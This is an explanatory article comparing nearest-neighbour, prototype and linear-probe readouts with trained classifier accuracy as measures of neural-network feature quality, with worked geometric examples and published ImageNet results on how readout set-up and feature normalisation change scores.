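# Simple readouts as measures of representation quality: nearest-neighbour, prototype and linear probes compared with trained classifier accuracy

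## What is a simple readout, and what is it compared with?

A simple readout is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal features of a neural network, keeping the network fixed, to judge how good those features are. Three readouts are common. The k-NN readout gives an input the most common label among its k nearest labelled examples. The prototype readout gives it the class whose average feature vector is nearest. The linear probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on labelled features. Researchers usually compare each readout's test accuracy with that of a classifier trained in a more ordinary way. There are several such ways, and what the comparison measures depends on which one was used.

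### Encoder, features and head

A classification network turns an input x, say a photograph, into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The work happens in steps called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, using weights that training has set. For the purposes of readouts it helps to cut the network in two just before the last layer. Everything up to the cut is the encoder, φ, and the last layer is the output head, W, so the whole network is

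f(x) = Wφ(x).

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of x, which many papers call its "representation", and W is a matrix with one row per class. If φ(x) has 4,096 entries and there are 1,000 classes, W has about four million weights. Most heads also add a constant to each score, which the formula leaves out.

Where to cut the network is partly a convention. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) divides an encoder architecture into four parts: an embedding that turns the data into a sequence of vectors, a backbone that processes the sequence, a step that extracts one vector from it, and a task-specific head. The first three make up φ. One can also cut earlier and read features from a middle layer. But the cut just before the head is special because the head is linear, so training directly pushes the last features towards being linearly separable,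 as Alain and Bengio (2016) explain in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Any such separability in earlier layers is a by-product. A linear probe on the last features also has the same form as the head it replaces.

Ordinary supervised training uses labelled examples and adjusts φ and W together. Self-supervised pre-training adjusts only the encoder, using unlabelled data and a task whose answers come from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard examples: predicting a hidden word in a sentence, reconstructing hidden patches of an image, or producing similar features for two altered copies of one image. Such training often needs extra layers. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (Ozbulak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers afterwards discard these layers, keep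 the encoder, and separately train a layer that maps features to classes.

There are two ways to train a new classifier on top of an encoder. Freezing the encoder keeps its weights fixed, so only the classifier is trained. Fine-tuning trains the classifier and also continues training all the encoder's weights on the labelled task. Every readout uses frozen features.

A readout experiment also needs more care with data than ordinary training does, because both the encoder and the readout must be trained. Researchers train the encoder on some data, fit the readout on a labelled training set (a k-NN readout merely stores this set), and score it on a separate test set. The encoder and the readout often share their training images. ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 held back for validation. A self-supervised encoder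 is trained on the training images without labels, the readout is then fitted on the same images with labels, and the held-back images serve as the test. Scoring on held-back data matters even for a classifier this simple. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe on very many features can overfit, and that a probe able to fit arbitrary labels would give a meaningless measurement.

### Why not just use the network's own accuracy?

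A self-supervised encoder has φ but no class weights W for the classes of interest, so somebody has to supply a classifier before accuracy can be measured. Supervised networks have the same problem when the classes change. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, point out that W is valid only for the training classes. In face recognition, for instance, the people at test time are not the people in the training set, so the trained head is useless and only the features carry over.

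When a suitable head does exist, its accuracy depends on φ and W together and is a poor measure of either alone. Swapping the rows of W for "cat" and "dog" in a good network makes it misclassify nearly every cat and dog, but leaves its features unchanged, so a readout fitted to them scores the same as before. A readout's score can also change while the network's accuracy stays the same. If every feature vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and W is replaced by WA⁻¹, the network computes the same function, since WA⁻¹Aφ(x) = Wφ(x). But A may stretch some directions of the feature space and shrink others, which can change an input's nearest neighbours and therefore the k-NN score.

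A readout replaces a head of unknown quality with a standard classifier that is the same for every network under comparison. According to Balestriero and colleagues, linear probes are popular partly because a linear classifier has so little power of its own that its accuracy depends heavily on the features. A low score can still mean either poor features or decent features in an arrangement that this particular readout cannot use.

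Simple readouts also take less compute than fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network. Balestriero and colleagues mention fine-tuning recipes that use between a fifth and twice the compute of pre-training. A readout needs only one pass of the data through the encoder, because one can store the features and reuse them. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, they could run about 100 images a second through the network but read stored features for about 6,000 a second.

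### Four kinds of trained accuracy

Papers compare readouts with "the trained model" or "supervised performance", and these phrases cover at least four different numbers.

| Accuracy | What the labels train | What a comparison with a readout asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head accuracy | φ and W together, in the original training | Does the network's own head make good use of its features? |
| Accuracy with a retrained head | A new W on a frozen φ | Does a simpler readout miss class information that a linear layer can find? |
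| Fine-tuned accuracy | All weights, starting from the pre-trained φ | How much does the task gain when the features may change? |
| Accuracy from scratch | All weights, from a random start | Are ready-made features better than what the task's own labels can produce? |

Head accuracy is what most people mean by "the network's own" accuracy. The readout gap is readout accuracy minus head accuracy, and it is meaningful only when both are measured on the same test data with the same classes. For example, two accuracies in *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) can't be subtracted to give a readout gap because they come from different datasets. The network's own head had an error rate of 42.9%, or an accuracy of 57.1%, when sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A linear readout on the network's frozen features reached 86.9% on Caltech-101, a much smaller object-recognition set.

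A retrained head is a linear probe if it uses the last features and the original labels. It has its own row because it separates two explanations for a readout gap. If a k-NN readout does worse than the original head but a retrained linear head does well, the frozen features hold the class information in linear form and only the distances between them are unhelpful. If the retrained head beats the original one, the original W was not the best available for those features. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum, and "the best linear head on the training set" is a reasonably definite target.

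Fine-tuned accuracy is a less direct measure of the original features, because fine-tuning replaces them. It measures how good a starting point they were. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) reports early results from Girshick and colleagues on detecting objects in the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. Off-the-shelf features scored 46.2 in mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, which was about 10 points above the previous best. Fine-tuning raised this to 53.1. I read the 6.9-point gain as the value of adapting the encoder to the task, not as evidence that the frozen features were poor.

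Comparing a pre-trained encoder with a network trained from scratch tests whether the pre-training helped. Wu and colleagues pre-trained encoders without labels, then fine-tuned them on small labelled portions of ImageNet, from 1% to 20% of the images. With 1% labelled, their method beat a network trained from scratch on the same labels by 10 points of top-5 accuracy (which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five highest scores). The two rival pre-training methods in the same test did not beat training from scratch. Donahue and colleagues observe that a large network with little training data will generally overfit dramatically, which makes training from scratch much easier to beat on small datasets than on ImageNet. Pre-training can still win when labels are plentiful, though. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks,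 Knott and colleagues, 2024) cites results in which self-supervised pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the same dataset gave higher accuracy than supervised training from random weights.

Wu and colleagues also compared their encoder with one pre-trained on labelled data. After fine-tuning for object detection, their unsupervised ResNet-50 scored 65.4 and the supervised one 76.2. This comparison tests whether labels produce a better encoder, but it doesn't measure how well a simple readout would do on either.

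The most relevant evaluation depends on how the encoder will be used. Marks and colleagues treat all these evaluations as proxies for performance on untried tasks, and match them to uses. Fine-tuned accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who plans to fine-tune on a small specialist dataset. Someone who wants to store features and cluster them without training the network further will use only the frozen features, so a readout is a much closer proxy for that use.

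### Where the practice came from

Readouts on deep networks began as a practical tool. In 2013 many recognition tasks had too few labelled images to train a large network, so Donahue and colleagues trained one on ImageNet, froze it, and used the activations of its late layers as image descriptors. On Caltech-101, a linear classifier trained on these descriptors with 30 examples per class reached 86.9% accuracy. This was 2.6 points above the previous best method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, and more than 20 points above an earlier two-layer convolutional network. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite even, since neither earlier method used ImageNet's labels.

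The following year, Razavian and colleagues extended the idea to tasks increasingly different from the one the network was trained on: other object photographs, indoor scenes, bird species, attributes of people, and retrieval of particular buildings. They used OverFeat, a publicly available ImageNet network. For each classification task, they trained a linear support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes, on vectors of 4,096 features from the network. They concluded that any new recognition algorithm must be compared with the baseline of "generic deep features + simple classifier". On indoor scenes, however, this basic method reached only 58.4%, compared with 64.0% for a specialised system. It rose to 69.0% after they added cropped and rotated training images and rescaled the features, without changing the encoder.

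Alain and Bengio changed the purpose by using linear probes to look inside a network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. To keep the probes from affecting the network they were measuring, they blocked the training signal from flowing back from the probe into the network. They also noted that the labels can differ from those the network trained on, so a probe can test for any property someone can label. Balestriero and colleagues trace linear probing as a test of self-supervised encoders to papers by Zhang and colleagues from the same period, 2016 and 2017.

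By 2018 the linear classifier was the standard test for unsupervised features, but Wu and colleagues saw no reason why features from one training task should be linearly separable for some unknown other task. Their own method trained an encoder to tell each image from every other using the similarity between feature vectors, and they argued for testing it with a k-NN readout, which uses the same similarities. On ImageNet their ResNet-50 scored 46.5% with k-NN and 54.0% with a linear classifier, though k-NN used the final 128 numbers and the linear classifier used an earlier, larger layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, k-NN scored higher, at 80.8% compared with 75.4% for the linear classifier.

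The contrast with a competing method, the split-brain autoencoder, was starker. With an AlexNet encoder, an early ImageNet design, the split-brain autoencoder scored 35.4% at its best layer under a linear classifier, close to the 35.6% that Wu and colleagues got with the same architecture. Under k-NN it scored only 11.8%, against their 31.3%. The two encoders therefore look about equal on linear scores alone. But the k-NN comparison was not neutral here either, because Wu and colleagues' method was trained on the same similarities that k-NN uses.

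Both k-NN and linear probes are still used. In 2023 Ozbulak and colleagues found that k-NN had been more popular early on and that most recent methods reported linear or fine-tuned accuracy, but *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports k-NN and linear scores side by side on a frozen encoder. The two tests agree more closely in some studies than in others. *Less Is More* (2026), on pre-training with satellite images, prefers k-NN as the more direct evaluation and finds that k-NN results largely match those of linear probes. In *DINO-MX* (2025), k-NN scores 10 to 25% higher than the linear probe on two sets of medical images. The paper attributes the difference to non-linear structure in the features, which is plausible, but a badly fitted probe would produce the same pattern.

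## How do the three readouts work, and what do they assume about the features?

All three readouts use the same table of labelled features. To build it, researchers run n labelled inputs through the frozen encoder and store each d-dimensional feature vector zᵢ = φ(xᵢ) with its label yᵢ. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, n is 1.28 million, d is 2,048, and there are K = 1,000 classes. The readouts differ in how they use the table to classify a new feature vector z. The prototype readout is the simplest, and its failures help explain the other two.

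### The prototype readout

The first step is to average the features of each class c, where n_c is the number of labelled examples in the class:

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ zᵢ, summed over the examples with yᵢ = c.

The second step is to assign each new input to the class with the nearest average, i.e. the smallest ‖z − μ_c‖².

The readout's only settings are the distance measure and any rescaling of the features beforehand. It also needs very little computation. Computing the averages takes one pass through the table, and classifying an input takes about K × d multiplications, or 2 million in the ImageNet case.

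This rule is a linear classifier, although it doesn't look like one. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class wins. Dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the highest score:

s_c(z) = μ_c·z − ‖μ_c‖²/2.

So the prototype readout has the same form as an output head, with weights μ_c and bias −‖μ_c‖²/2, but its weights don't need to be trained. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024) proves this for two classes, although it calls the rule a "nearest neighbor classifier", so it helps to check which rule a paper means by that name. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, derive the same scores multiplied by two. They trained encoders specifically for this rule, and they guess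 that such a simple rule works well because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

The boundary between two classes is the set of points equally far from both class averages. It crosses the line joining the averages at a right angle, at the line's midpoint. The boundary does not depend on how the examples scatter around their averages.

Ignoring the scatter is justified if the classes are equally common and each has a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction. The density of class c at z is then proportional to exp(−‖z − μ_c‖²/2σ²), with the same constant for every class. The most probable class at z is therefore the one with the nearest mean, and no other rule can have a lower error rate. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh and Crowley, 2019) derives this as a special case of a more general rule that also covers unequal class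 frequencies and spreads. If class c makes up a share π_c of the inputs, its score should gain σ² log π_c, which moves the boundary towards the rarer class. If the classes have different spreads, the best boundary is generally curved, so no linear readout can match it.

### Stretched classes

Features often vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes in two dimensions have means (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which differ by 2 along each axis. Both classes have variance 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, so their standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, and each class forms a long, flat ellipse.

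The prototype readout weights the two axes equally because the means differ equally on both, so in effect it classifies by the sum z₁ + z₂. Each class's average sum is 2 away from the boundary, and the standard deviation of the sum is √9.25, or about 3.04. The boundary is therefore about 0.66 standard deviations from each average, which gives an accuracy of about 74.5%.

The second axis alone would do far better, with 97.7% accuracy, because each mean is 1 away from the boundary and the standard deviation is 0.5, a margin of two standard deviations. The first axis carries a little information about the class (63% accuracy on its own), but the prototype readout gives it so much weight that its noise swamps the signal from the second axis.

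Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that goes back to Fisher in 1936, corrects for this. It still assumes that every class has the same spread, but it allows that spread to be stretched. Its score for class c is

δ_c(z) = μ_c·Σ⁻¹z − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within classes. To estimate Σ, one subtracts from each labelled example the average of its own class and computes the covariance of what remains, pooled over all classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the classes are wide. In the example, the weights that separate the two classes are Σ⁻¹(2, 2) = (2/9, 8), so the second axis counts 36 times as much as the first. The accuracy is about 97.9%, which is the best possible for these two classes.

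One can also rescale the features instead of changing the prototype rule. Dividing the first axis by 3 and the second by 0.5 makes both classes round, with unit variance. Their means now differ by (2/3, 4), a distance of 4.06, so the boundary is 2.03 standard deviations from each, and the prototype readout also scores 97.9%. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) gives the general result that, after multiplying the features by Σ^(−1/2), the best rule for equally common Gaussian classes is to choose the nearest class mean. The rescaling adds no information to the features, so the 23-point gap in this example came entirely from the units of the two axes.

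In practice, Σ is hard to estimate because with 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, explain that when there are many features relative to examples, the estimate can be far from the true covariance or have no inverse. LDA can then perform poorly even on data that fit its assumptions perfectly. One old remedy is to replace the estimate Σ̂ with a mixture, (1 − γ)Σ̂ + γI, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This gives ordinary LDA at γ = 0 and, if the classes are equally common, the prototype readout at γ = 1. The prototype readout can therefore be seen as LDA without an estimate of the spread, which may well be a worthwhile simplification when labels are scarce.

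### The linear probe

LDA computes its weights from class averages and a covariance matrix. A linear probe learns them from the labels directly, by trial and error. The usual version is logistic regression:

1. Give each class a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c, all starting at zero.
2. For each labelled example, turn the scores w_c·zᵢ + b_c into probabilities, p_c(zᵢ) = exp(w_c·zᵢ + b_c) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·zᵢ + bₖ).
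3. Measure the loss, which is the average of −log p_c(zᵢ) with c set to the correct class. Many set-ups add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat from step 2.

Without the penalty, and with a step of size ε, the change to w_c in step 4 is

ε · (1/n) Σᵢ (1[yᵢ = c] − p_c(zᵢ)) zᵢ,

where 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 for examples of class c and 0 for all others. An example of class c that gets too low a probability pulls w_c towards itself. An example of another class pushes w_c away to the extent that the probe mistakes it for class c. Examples that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly have almost no effect.

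All the probabilities start at 1/K, so if the classes are the same size, the first training step changes w_c by (ε/K)(μ_c − μ̄), where μ̄ is the average of all the features. Since μ̄ is the same for every class, it doesn't affect comparisons between them. A linear probe therefore starts in the same directions as the prototype readout. Later steps turn the weights, because the examples that still have high loss dominate the sum. With the stretched classes, the weights start proportional to (1, 1) and turn towards (1, 36) during training.

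The probe needs a flat boundary that separates the classes well, but it assumes nothing about how the classes spread out on either side. Shen and Dong describe the trade-off with LDA, in which the weight vectors of all classes share one matrix, Σ⁻¹, whereas logistic regression learns each vector independently. LDA has fewer quantities to learn and can generalise better when the classes do share the same spread, but logistic regression is more flexible when they don't.

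Stretching the features can't change the best accuracy that a linear rule can reach, because new weights can undo the stretching, just as they can in an output head. But this applies to the best possible probe, and a probe fitted to a finite number of labels can still suffer. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, analyse a probe fitted by least squares, whose weights β minimise

‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

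where Z is the table of features and y the list of targets. They compare isotropic features with stretched features that have the same total variance. Without a penalty, the stretched features give weights that vary more from one training sample to another. With a penalty, there is always some task on which the stretched features give a larger systematic error. The reason is that an axis with a small spread needs a large weight to have any influence, and the penalty discourages large weights. In the example above, the useful axis happens to be the narrow one. The penalty result says "some task", though, not "every task". If the classes differ along the wide axis instead, the same stretching makes the probe's job easier.

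A linear probe has more settings than the other readouts: the step size, the number of passes through the data, the penalty, and the optimiser. Balestriero and colleagues give around 100 passes as typical, and mention that some researchers train many probes at once with different settings, since each is so small. On stored ImageNet features, each pass takes about 2.6 trillion multiplications to compute the scores and as many again for the weight changes, so 100 passes take about 5 × 10¹⁴. Once trained, the probe takes as little compute to use as the prototype readout. Training the probe while the encoder is still training, without letting it influence the encoder, takes less compute than training it afterwards. This is only an approximation, because the features keep changing, but in one example from Balestriero and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the scores were close to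 those of a probe trained afterwards.

### A problem that no line can solve

Now take four tight clusters of equal size, centred on (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An example's label is the sign of the product of its two coordinates, so the first two clusters form the positive class and the last two form the negative class. Each class occupies two opposite corners of a square.

Both class averages are at the origin, so the prototype readout can't distinguish the classes and scores 50%. In a real sample the averages would differ slightly by chance, but the resulting boundary would still pass close to the origin, and almost any such line puts one cluster of each class on each side. LDA fails for the same reason, since it also uses the class averages.

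The best straight line scores 75%. It separates one corner, say (1, 1), from the other three, which classifies that cluster and both negative clusters correctly. No line can get all four right. A logistic regression probe won't find this line if the clusters are perfectly balanced. Starting from zero weights, its first step is proportional to the differences between the class averages, which are zero. Because the loss is convex, this means zero weights are already the minimum, so the probe performs at chance. Logistic regression minimises its loss rather than the number of errors, so a probe can score well below the best linear rule.

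The features in this example are very well organised. Each cluster is tight and contains only one class, so a k-NN readout scores 100%. A probe with an extra non-linear layer could also separate the classes. Balestriero and colleagues recommend such a probe when classes aren't linearly separable, but they warn that it overfits more easily. In their example, the non-linear probe performed best after a few passes through the training data and got worse when trained for the usual 100.

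Classes made of several clusters also occur in practice. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) calls the nearest-mean rule rather weak on data that don't group around their class means. In *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning*, Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues (2019) classified characters by alphabet, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Characters from the same alphabet can look quite different, so each class naturally forms separate clusters. With ten alphabets to choose from and ten labelled characters from each, prototypes scored 65.6% and nearest neighbours 92.4%. A third method, whose decisions are linear in the features, scored 61.9%.

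The order reversed on mini-ImageNet, a reduced set of ImageNet photographs. Prototypes scored 66.1% and nearest neighbours 59.4% with five classes and five labelled examples of each.

Allen and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each rule, so these weren't frozen readouts. With only one labelled example per class, the class average is that example, so the prototype and nearest-neighbour rules are identical. Their scores on mini-ImageNet still differed, at 47.0% and 49.6%. As a rough estimate, then, differences in training accounted for two or three points there, much less than the 27-point gap on alphabets.

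The same experiments show that an encoder can gather the inputs it was trained on from a class into one cluster, but not new ones from that class. When Allen and colleagues trained an encoder for prototypes on some of the characters in each alphabet, it assigned those characters to the right alphabet 92.4% of the time, and other characters from the same alphabets 77.7% of the time.

### The k-NN readout

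The k-NN readout needs no fitting at all. Balestriero and colleagues describe the version that is common for self-supervised encoders:

1. Store the labelled features, usually after scaling each vector to length 1.
2. For a new input, compute the similarity z·zᵢ to every stored vector. For vectors of length 1 this is the cosine of the angle between them.
3. Keep the k stored examples with the highest similarity.
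4. Let them vote, and predict the class with the most votes.

For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and ordinary distance give the same ranking, because ‖z − zᵢ‖² = 2 − 2z·zᵢ. In the plain version, each neighbour has one vote. In a common weighted version, neighbour i has a vote of exp(z·zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 0.1, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts e², or about 7.4, times as much as one with similarity 0.7. A very large T makes the votes nearly equal, as in the plain version. Balestriero and colleagues say that weighting usually gives more accurate results but adds one more setting.

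The main setting is k, and a bad choice can ruin the score. Suppose each of the four clusters above has m labelled examples. For any k up to m, all the neighbours of a test input come from its own cluster, and the score is 100%. At k = 3m, the neighbours also include every example in the two adjacent clusters, which belong to the other class. The wrong class then wins the vote two to one for every test input, and the score is 0%.

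k-NN is convenient because it needs no training, but it still takes memory and computation. The full ImageNet feature table takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing one test image with every row takes 2.6 billion multiplications, 1,280 times as many as the prototype readout. For all 50,000 validation images, that comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of the computation needed to fit a linear probe on stored features. k-NN saves more by needing less tuning, since a linear probe may need several fits to find good settings. Fitting a probe also takes much more computation if researchers alter the training images on every pass, because they must then rerun the encoder each time.

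k-NN assumes that nearby points mostly share a label. A class can form any number of clusters, of any shape. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, make the assumption more exact. The k nearest of n labelled examples lie in a ball around z that holds roughly a share k/n of the distribution. The prediction is reliable if the most common class in that ball is also the most probable class at z itself. This condition is easy to satisfy far from a class boundary, however irregular the distribution is there, but near a boundary it depends on how far the ball extends to the other side.

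### Cover and Hart's bound

A single-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each example the label of the closest labelled example. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, with unlimited labels, its error is at most about twice the lowest error that any rule could achieve.

The argument is short for two classes. Let q be the probability that an input with features z belongs to the first class. The best possible rule chooses the more probable class, so it errs with probability r = min(q, 1 − q). The average of r over all inputs is called the Bayes error, R\*. With enough labels, the nearest neighbour is so close to z that its own label is also the first class with probability q. The 1-NN rule errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all inputs gives the bound on the limiting error R₁:

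R\* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*).

If the features make an error R\* of 10% unavoidable in a two-class problem, 1-NN will end up with an error between 10% and 18%. If the features separate the classes perfectly, its error goes to zero. For K classes, Cover and Hart's upper limit is R\*(2 − K·R\*/(K − 1)), which is at most twice R\*.

The bound assumes that the labelled and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and that the number of labels goes to infinity. According to *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981), Cover and Hart's original proof also required the features to have a density, with both the density and q continuous almost everywhere. Devroye removed this condition and proved the result for all distributions on a finite-dimensional space, which Stone had already shown implicitly. The need for infinitely many labels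 remains a serious restriction, and *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the upper bound to cover finite samples.

Using more neighbours brings the limit closer to R\*. Devroye, in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, gives a formula for odd k from 5 upwards. The formula puts the limit at no more than 1.73 times R\* for k = 5 and 1.11 times for k = 21. If k grows with the number of labels but more slowly, the error converges to R\*, as Chaudhuri and Dasgupta recount.

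R\* is the lowest error possible from the features, not from the original inputs. If the encoder has removed the difference between two classes, R\* is high and no readout can recover that difference. But k-NN does not need round classes. In the stretched example R\* is about 2.1%, so with enough labels 1-NN would reach an accuracy of at least 95.8%, while the prototype readout would stay at 74.5% however many labels it had.

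### One useful axis among 401

A guarantee that assumes infinitely many labels can be of little use for predicting the result of a real experiment. In the following example, the first feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and another 400 features are noise, each independent of the class and with a variance of 1. The first feature determines the class, so R\* is zero, and Cover and Hart's bound implies that 1-NN's error rate approaches zero as the number of labels grows.

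On each noise axis, the difference between two examples has a variance of 2, so its square averages 2. Over 400 noise axes, this adds an average of 800 to the squared distance between the examples, with a standard deviation of about 57. The useful axis adds only 2² = 4 if the examples belong to different classes, and nothing if they belong to the same class. The nearest neighbour is therefore determined mostly by noise.

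With one labelled example from each class, the one from the correct class is nearer about 52% of the time. Adding labels improves accuracy very slowly, and with 10,000 labels, half from each class, 1-NN scores only about 58%. In 401 dimensions, the nearest of those 10,000 examples is typically at a distance of about 25, not much closer than the average of 28. A larger k helps a lot because the small advantage of the correct class adds up over many votes. With k = 200, accuracy is roughly 90%.

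A linear probe does almost perfectly with the same 10,000 labels. It can put nearly all its weight on the first axis, and there are far more labels than axes, so it can tell the useful axis from the noise. (With fewer labels than axes, it would overfit.)

Prototypes also do well here. Averaging over 5,000 examples per class cancels nearly all of the noise, so the two class averages differ by 2 on the useful axis and by close to zero on every other. For a new input, the remaining errors on the 400 noise axes shift the comparison by a standard deviation of only about 0.4, against a margin of 2. Comparing the input with individual examples works much less well, because each example brings all its own noise. A similar effect may explain why prototypes beat neighbours on mini-ImageNet in Allen and colleagues' five-example test.

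### What a score implies about the geometry

Either the k-NN score or the linear score can be higher. With the four clusters, k-NN scores 100% and the best line scores 75%. With 400 noise axes and 10,000 labels, a linear probe is nearly perfect and 1-NN is not much better than chance. Neither order is therefore a sign of an error in the experiment. Wu and colleagues saw one order on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10.

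The prototype readout is a linear classifier, so it can't beat the best linear rule. It can still beat a linear probe that was trained with too few labels or poor settings.

| Readout | What it needs | What a high score implies | What a low score can mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | Each class gathers around its average, with a similar spread in every direction | One point per class is enough to tell the classes apart, so a good linear rule exists | Stretched classes, or several clusters per class |
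| Linear probe | A flat boundary separates the classes | Some weighting of the features separates the classes, possibly along directions that make up very little of the total variation | Curved or interleaved classes, too few labels, or a badly fitted probe |
| k-NN | The nearest labelled examples mostly share the input's class | Each class has its own neighbourhoods, of any number and shape | Class differences that are small compared with other variation, too few labels, or a bad choice of k |

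A low score on any of the three readouts can also mean that the features lack the class information. A high score from another readout on the same features rules this out.

A linear probe's lead over k-NN also has a different cause from a k-NN lead over a linear probe. With unlimited labels and a suitably growing k, k-NN approaches the lowest error the features allow, so no linear probe can keep a lower error indefinitely. If a linear probe scores higher, there are too few labels for the number of directions in which the features vary, or k is poorly chosen. The split-brain autoencoder, which did much worse on k-NN than on a linear classifier, seems to have class information that is obscured by other variation, though its scores alone can't prove this. If k-NN beats a well-fitted linear probe that had plenty of labels, more labels won't close the gap, because the best boundary isn't flat.

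A low prototype score is easier to investigate when the linear score is high. One can rescale the features by the within-class covariance and rerun the prototype readout. If the score rises to the level of the linear probe, as it does for the two stretched classes, the stretching caused the low score. If it stays low, the classes probably don't share the same spread, so no single rescaling can make them all round.

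## How much does the score depend on how the readout is set up?

The set-up of a readout can change its score by tens of points while the encoder stays the same. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, took published image encoders and fitted linear probes to each of them with three published training recipes. The recipes came with DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE, three methods of self-supervised pre-training. DINO and MoCo v3 train an encoder to produce similar features for altered copies of an image, and MAE (masked autoencoder) trains it to reconstruct hidden patches. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

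| Encoder | k-NN | Probe, DINO recipe | Probe, MoCo v3 recipe | Probe, MAE recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 74.4 | 76.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 |
| MAE | 27.3 | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 |
| DeiT (trained with labels) | 79.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.2 |

Each self-supervised encoder in the table does best with its own method's recipe. MoCo v3 beats DINO by 2.7 points under the MoCo v3 recipe but trails it by 29 points under the DINO recipe.

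The recipes differ in batch size, optimiser and learning rate, and only the MAE recipe normalises the features before the linear layer. When Lee and colleagues added this step to the other two recipes, the MAE encoder scored 67.4% with both, and MoCo v3 scored 73.1% and 72.1%. Normalisation therefore accounts for most of the spread in scores between recipes.

### Why the scale of the features matters

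Normalising a feature here means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Probes usually do this with a batch normalisation layer, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images during training and uses running averages at test time. Lee and colleagues added this layer with its trainable parameters switched off, so the probe had no extra weights to learn.

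Normalisation, like any rescaling of the features, leaves the best possible linear probe unchanged, but it changes how far training gets in a fixed number of steps. If every feature is multiplied by s, each training step changes the weights s times as much, because the step is proportional to the features. Each weight also has s times as much influence on the scores, so the scores change s² times as fast. Features with a tenth of the usual spread therefore need a learning rate 100 times as high to reach the same point in the same number of steps, and at the usual rate the probe is undertrained. If the features are too large, the steps can overshoot.

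No single learning rate suits features with very different scales. In the earlier example of stretched classes, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, training is 36 times as fast along the wide axis as along the narrow one.

The k-NN readout has no training steps, so only the relative scales of the features matter. Multiplying all the features by the same number scales every distance by the same factor and leaves the neighbours unchanged. For two examples from the same stretched class, the squared distance averages 18 along the wide axis and 0.5 along the narrow one, so the wide axis accounts for most of the distance between them.

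This difference between the readouts helps explain the results of Marks and colleagues, who scored 26 encoders with and without normalisation. Results for four of the encoders are shown here, again on ImageNet. SimSiam learns from altered copies of images, and MaskFeat, like MAE, learns to fill in hidden patches.

| Encoder | Linear probe, without → with | k-NN, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
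| SimSiam | 38.1 → 69.2 | 57.5 → 57.9 |
| MaskFeat | 3.7 → 51.7 | 13.7 → 30.0 |
| MAE | 58.7 → 66.7 | 26.6 → 47.7 |
| DINO | 76.7 → 77.6 | 74.7 → 74.9 |

SimSiam gained 31 points with the linear probe and almost nothing with k-NN. This would be expected if its features were small but fairly even in scale, because k-NN would already have found the right neighbours, while the probe would not have finished training. MaskFeat and MAE gained on both readouts, which suggests that some of their features were much larger than others. DINO changed by less than a point, so its features were probably well scaled already.

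SimSiam's results on Caltech-256 also fit this explanation. This set of object photographs is much smaller, so each pass gives fewer training steps, and normalisation raised the linear score from 7.8% to 83.9%. From the lower score alone, one would have concluded that the features were useless for these objects, although k-NN scored 69.7% on the same features.

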